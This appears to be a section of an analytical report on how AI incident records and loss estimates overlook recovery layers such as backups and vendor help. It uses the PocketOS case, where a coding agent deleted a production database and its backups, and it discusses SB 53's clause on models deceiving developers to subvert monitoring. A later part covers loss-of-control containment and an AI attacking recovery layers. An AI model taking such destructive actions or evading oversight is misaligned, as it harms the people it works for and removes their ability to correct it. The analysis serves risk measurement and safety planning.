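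Researchers who use these collections often narrow them further. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled all three into 1,901 incidents and kept only events in which harm occurred. That is sensible for counting harm, but it removes every event in which a recovery layer prevented all harm.

Such a rule discards cases like one in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which reviews the 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. A sepsis alert, reportedly generated by AI, nearly led staff to give a dialysis patient fluids that may have been inappropriate, but a clinician intervened. The entry records both the danger and the intervention that stopped it. Atherton says the database captures only a fraction of what happens, and it presumably captures an even smaller fraction of the rescues that never reached the news.

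The MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity ratings don't measure the harm that recovery prevented. The tracker rates incidents on ten kinds of harm, including harm to infrastructure, property and finances. For each kind, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), it gives separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 ratings for each of 1,498 incidents. The ratings also only rank incidents. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so an analyst can't multiply the ratings by probabilities to get an expected loss.

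Severe incidents are also so rare that trends in severity are unreliable. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of the self-driving vehicle incidents were rated negligible or minor, and only three were rated substantial. The analysis found weak evidence that incidents were becoming more severe (p = 0.078), but a few more or fewer crashes could have changed that result.

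### Incidents that companies must report by law

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". The definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An event has to lead to one of these results, directly or indirectly, so a near miss doesn't count. The reporting deadline is two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise.

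The word "irreversible" could make the duty to report depend on hidden slack. Suppose a faulty agent cuts off a city's electricity and technicians restore it by hand within six hours, as they did in Ukraine. On a literal reading, the disruption is serious but reversible, so the utility would have to report it only if it also caused another kind of reportable harm. A utility that had dismissed its technicians might have to report the same fault. Regulators may read the word less literally, but if they don't, a rise in reports could come from weaker recovery rather than worse agents.

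California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most capable AI models ("frontier models"), also focuses on realised harm. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model if either results in death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

SB 53 requires developers to report only one kind of event that has not yet harmed anyone. A developer must report when a model deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer normally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

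The table compares the definitions.

| Source | Can an event count if it caused no harm? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, as a near harm |
| AIAAIC | Yes, if it could have caused harm |
| OECD monitor | Yes, as a hazard |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | No |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | No |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Only for certain deception by a frontier model |

A deletion like the one at PocketOS would not qualify under SB 53, because it injured nobody and no catastrophic risk materialised. Legally required reports may not help outside researchers much either. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that European reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. The laws in California and New York don't require public disclosure.

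Other industries collect more information about near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Sidhu et al., 2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigations of near misses without assigning blame, and that banking rules treat near misses as data for managing risk, but it finds no widely adopted equivalent for AI. It also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Unlike a record of losses, a record of near misses could show how often someone's attention prevented a loss.

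### Scenario models and expert judgement

A scenario model estimates potential harm by starting from a failure an analyst imagines and working out what could follow. It can include recovery, but only through layers the analyst knows about. In the example above, an analyst who knew only about the planned backup would expect 10% of L to remain. That estimate is too high until both the informal copy and the vendor's help are gone.

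Experts can estimate either kind of harm, depending on the question. An engineer who hears "how bad would it be if an agent deleted the main database?" may think of the last time someone lost a database, including how it was recovered. It would be better to ask separately about L, each recovery layer and what could disable several layers at once. The answers would be less certain than a single number, but they would show which assumptions matter.

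Mengesha and colleagues rank expert judgement below both direct measurement and estimates that combine partial sources. They recommend giving no estimate if the experts can't agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Estimates of recovery could easily span more than that. Suppose experts put the chance that the planned backup works between 50% and 99%, the informal copy between 0% and 90%, and the vendor's help between 0% and 80%. The remaining share of L could then be anywhere from 0.02% to 50%, a 2,500-fold range. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because few companies would be at either extreme on all three, but it suggests that testing one layer may improve an estimate more than asking another expert.

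### PocketOS and a lost television season

Incident databases can easily miss a recovery, as the public records of the PocketOS deletion show. The company got its data back two days later, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* classes the event as realised harm with "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery.

The monitor's procedure makes such omissions likely. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model writes the summary and rates the severity from three news articles when the monitor adds an event. The monitor attaches further articles for only four days. A report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) was also written before the recovery and predicts that the reconstruction will take weeks.

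These entries overstate what PocketOS finally lost. But an entry that recorded only a disrupted weekend would make the deletion look minor, when without Railway's copy the company would have lost whatever it couldn't rebuild from emails and payment records. A useful entry would include both the actual loss and the likely loss without the copy, and identify the copy as the reason they differ.

The agent's command also made PocketOS's own backups unavailable, so in the model the company's r was close to zero for this mistake, and recovery depended on the vendor. Using the invented chances of rescue from earlier, the expected loss would be 91% of L for a customer who posted on the support forum and 19% for one with the chief executive's attention. The agent and the deletion are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how likely the vendor is to rescue the customer.

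A case from Swedish television in October 2026 shows that the reported cause of an incident can be wrong, as well as its estimated severity. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent had deleted the entire finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The report, summarised in Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026), relied on unnamed sources and put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI claim as disputed that same day.

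Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. TV4's investigation was not independent, but it is better evidence than the original claim, so the case should not count as an AI incident. The story persisted anyway. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, gives TV4's explanation below the headline but still tells readers that an agent deleted the season.

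The TV4 case is still a good example of recovery layers. The backup failed five weeks before the planned premiere on 22 November, but the raw footage survived, so editors could cut every episode again for broadcast in 2027. Keeping the footage was probably ordinary practice rather than hidden slack. If filming accounted for 70% of the season's cost and editing for 30% (invented figures), the footage limited the loss to 30% plus the cost of the delay. If someone had deleted the footage to save storage after the edit was finished, TV4 would have lost the season. A news report would probably have described both outcomes as "AI deletes entire season" and given the wrong cause each time.

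### When past losses become a poor guide

Lost slack can show up in the statistics in two ways. Suppose agents make 1,000 serious mistakes a year at companies with all three layers from the example, and the companies then lose their informal copies and their vendors' help. A database that includes every mistake and records the final loss will contain 1,000 incidents a year both before and after the change, but the average loss will rise from 3% of L to 10%. An analyst would correctly conclude that incidents had become more severe.

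Incident databases that rely on news reports seldom include every mistake. If only unrecovered losses reach the news, the same loss of slack would raise the number of recorded incidents from 30 to 100, each as severe as before. The increase would come from fewer recoveries, but people would probably attribute it to agents making more mistakes. Companies might then test their agents more carefully, which would help a little, but keeping better backup copies would restore most of the protection.

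Mengesha and colleagues warn against a related confusion. Raw counts mix together how much people use AI, how often each use leads to harm, and how often anyone reports it. Their method estimates use and harm separately, and then compares how fast each is growing. Recovery adds another factor:

recorded incidents = uses × mistakes per use × share not recovered × share reported

An analyst who has separated use from harm still can't tell whether harm per use rose because agents made more mistakes or because people reversed fewer of them. Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For operations, an analyst would learn more from two such questions than from one: how many companies that let agents change live databases needed to reverse a deletion in a given year, and how many of those companies could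 not.

A company would be slow to notice from its own incidents that it had lost slack, for the same reason that a few quiet years at Twitter proved little about rare failures. Even if each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a total loss, the company has a 12% chance of getting through 20 incidents without one.

An analyst who knew that a company's remaining share had risen from 3% to 10% could correct the old average by multiplying it by 3.3. In practice neither share is known, and no study seems to have measured whether lost slack has made AI incidents more severe. The arithmetic therefore shows how past losses could mislead, but the size of the error is unknown. Analysts who rely on old incidents should at least state which rescues they assume will still be possible.

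### Errors in the other direction

The potential loss L is only one part of the calculation, so taking hidden slack seriously does not justify treating every near miss as a disaster. Counting each mistake at the full value of L would make the estimate 33 times too high for a company with all three layers, and ten times too high for one with only the planned backup.

Counting entries can also mislead, because entries differ widely in scale. Atherton classes seven of the 109 new incidents as failures of agents or automated workflows. They include the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, where the data was recovered, and an agent that completed a programming task meant to teach a new contributor. Other entries in the database can each cover thousands of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two in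 the entries for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in the entries for 2025, a few of which described whole groups of users. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI.

New safeguards can also make estimates based on past losses too pessimistic. Suppose a company loses its informal copy and its vendor's goodwill, but the vendor adds an undo window for deletions. If the window works in 70% of the cases in which the planned backup fails, the share of cases with no recovery is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, the same as before. If it works in 90%, the share is only 1%. Railway's 48-hour delay is such a safeguard and would probably have reduced the PocketOS deletion to a short interruption.

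A successful safeguard can make the average incident look worse. Suppose that 90 of 100 incidents each have a 1% chance of causing a total loss and the other ten each have a 21% chance, which leads to three total losses on average. A new safeguard that prevents the 90 milder incidents cuts expected total losses by 30%, to 2.1, but raises average severity sevenfold because only the more severe incidents remain. An analyst who tracked only average severity would conclude that the safeguard had failed.

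These errors don't predictably cancel out. A company that has just dismissed its night shift will probably suffer more from each incident than its records suggest, while one that has just moved its backups out of its agents' reach will probably suffer less. You can't see either change in an average across all companies.

### Recovery after a catastrophe

Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk have their own version of the recovery problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Most earlier work tries to prevent such a situation, while Gruetzemacher asks what people could do once it has begun. They would first contain the system by cutting off the computers, networks or power it depends on, then remove the threat,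 and then recover.

Containing an AI incident can itself do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher divides incidents into three classes by how drastic a response they would justify. Class 0 incidents need only local measures, such as isolating a single data centre. Class 1 may require shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and class 2 a widespread shutdown of power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Recovery then means repairing the damage from the response as well as from the AI.

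This gives slack a second role. If a shutdown would prevent a share s of an expected harm H but cause damage K, it is worth ordering only if

s × H > K

A shutdown does less harm if hospitals can work on paper and utilities can restore power by hand, so officials can order one earlier and with less certainty about the threat. If those abilities have disappeared because AI agents do the work, the same shutdown does more harm, and officials have a stronger reason to wait while the harm from the threat grows. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing for shutdowns makes leaders more willing to order them, and that weak preparation leaves more to be done in recovery. One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios is a "slow capture", in which people lose control over years as they come to depend on AI and their own skills decline.

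Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock markets, for accidents in which systems interact too fast for people to follow. For an AI that actively resists, Gruetzemacher proposes increasingly severe measures that stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. This is a planning framework, not a forecast, so it doesn't estimate how likely recovery is. It also sets aside the problem of detecting the loss of control. Gruetzemacher calls preparation politically achievable, but that optimism is harder to share given that, as Gruetzemacher notes, no state has acted on existing research about feeding people after a catastrophe.

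Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put recovery directly into a formula. They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that nobody can reverse, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Let p be the probability that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if it happens. The probability of a catastrophe followed by a permanent outcome is

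p × (1 − Q)

The term 1 − Q plays the same role as Π(1 − rᵢ) in the model of a deleted database. In an invented example where p is 1% and Q is 90%, p(1 − Q) is 0.1%. If lost slack lowered Q to 70%, the product would rise to 0.3%, even though a catastrophe would be no more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures and stress that the formula is an accounting tool. They also add a separate term for permanent outcomes that arrive without a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of influence, which backups would do little to counter.

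Estimates shouldn't multiply the failure probabilities of protections as if they were independent when one cause can disable several of them. Emergency services, power companies and repair crews may look like separate layers, but all of them need communications. If a power failure stops the telephones, crews can't coordinate the repair that would restore service. Even if there are enough spare parts and skilled people, they may not get to the right place.

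Small software incidents can help test this reasoning, but they can't provide a value for Q. The loss of Maersk's controllers shows that many copies may fail together, and the PocketOS recovery shows that a copy outside the agent's reach may survive. Both lessons plausibly apply to larger systems. The success rates don't, because in every case people relied on outside services that still worked. Maersk had an aircraft to carry its data to Britain, Hydro could buy printers at a local shop, and Railway's engineers had electricity and only a few customers to help. An AI that resisted control might also deliberately attack the recovery layers, much as the attacker behind xz avoided the checks that people were likely to make.

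For the same reason, a failed recovery at one company is weak evidence about whether humanity could recover from a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, and that past disasters have caused enormous losses without ending civilisation. This doesn't guarantee recovery from a new kind of disaster, but anyone who argues that the damage would be permanent has to explain why every route to recovery would fail.

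Regional disasters such as Hurricanes Sandy and Maria are a better guide than deleted databases, because they make outside help scarce. Even after those hurricanes, most of the United States was undamaged and could send money, equipment and workers. After a worldwide failure, no undamaged region could send help, so recovery would probably be slower than in any of these cases.
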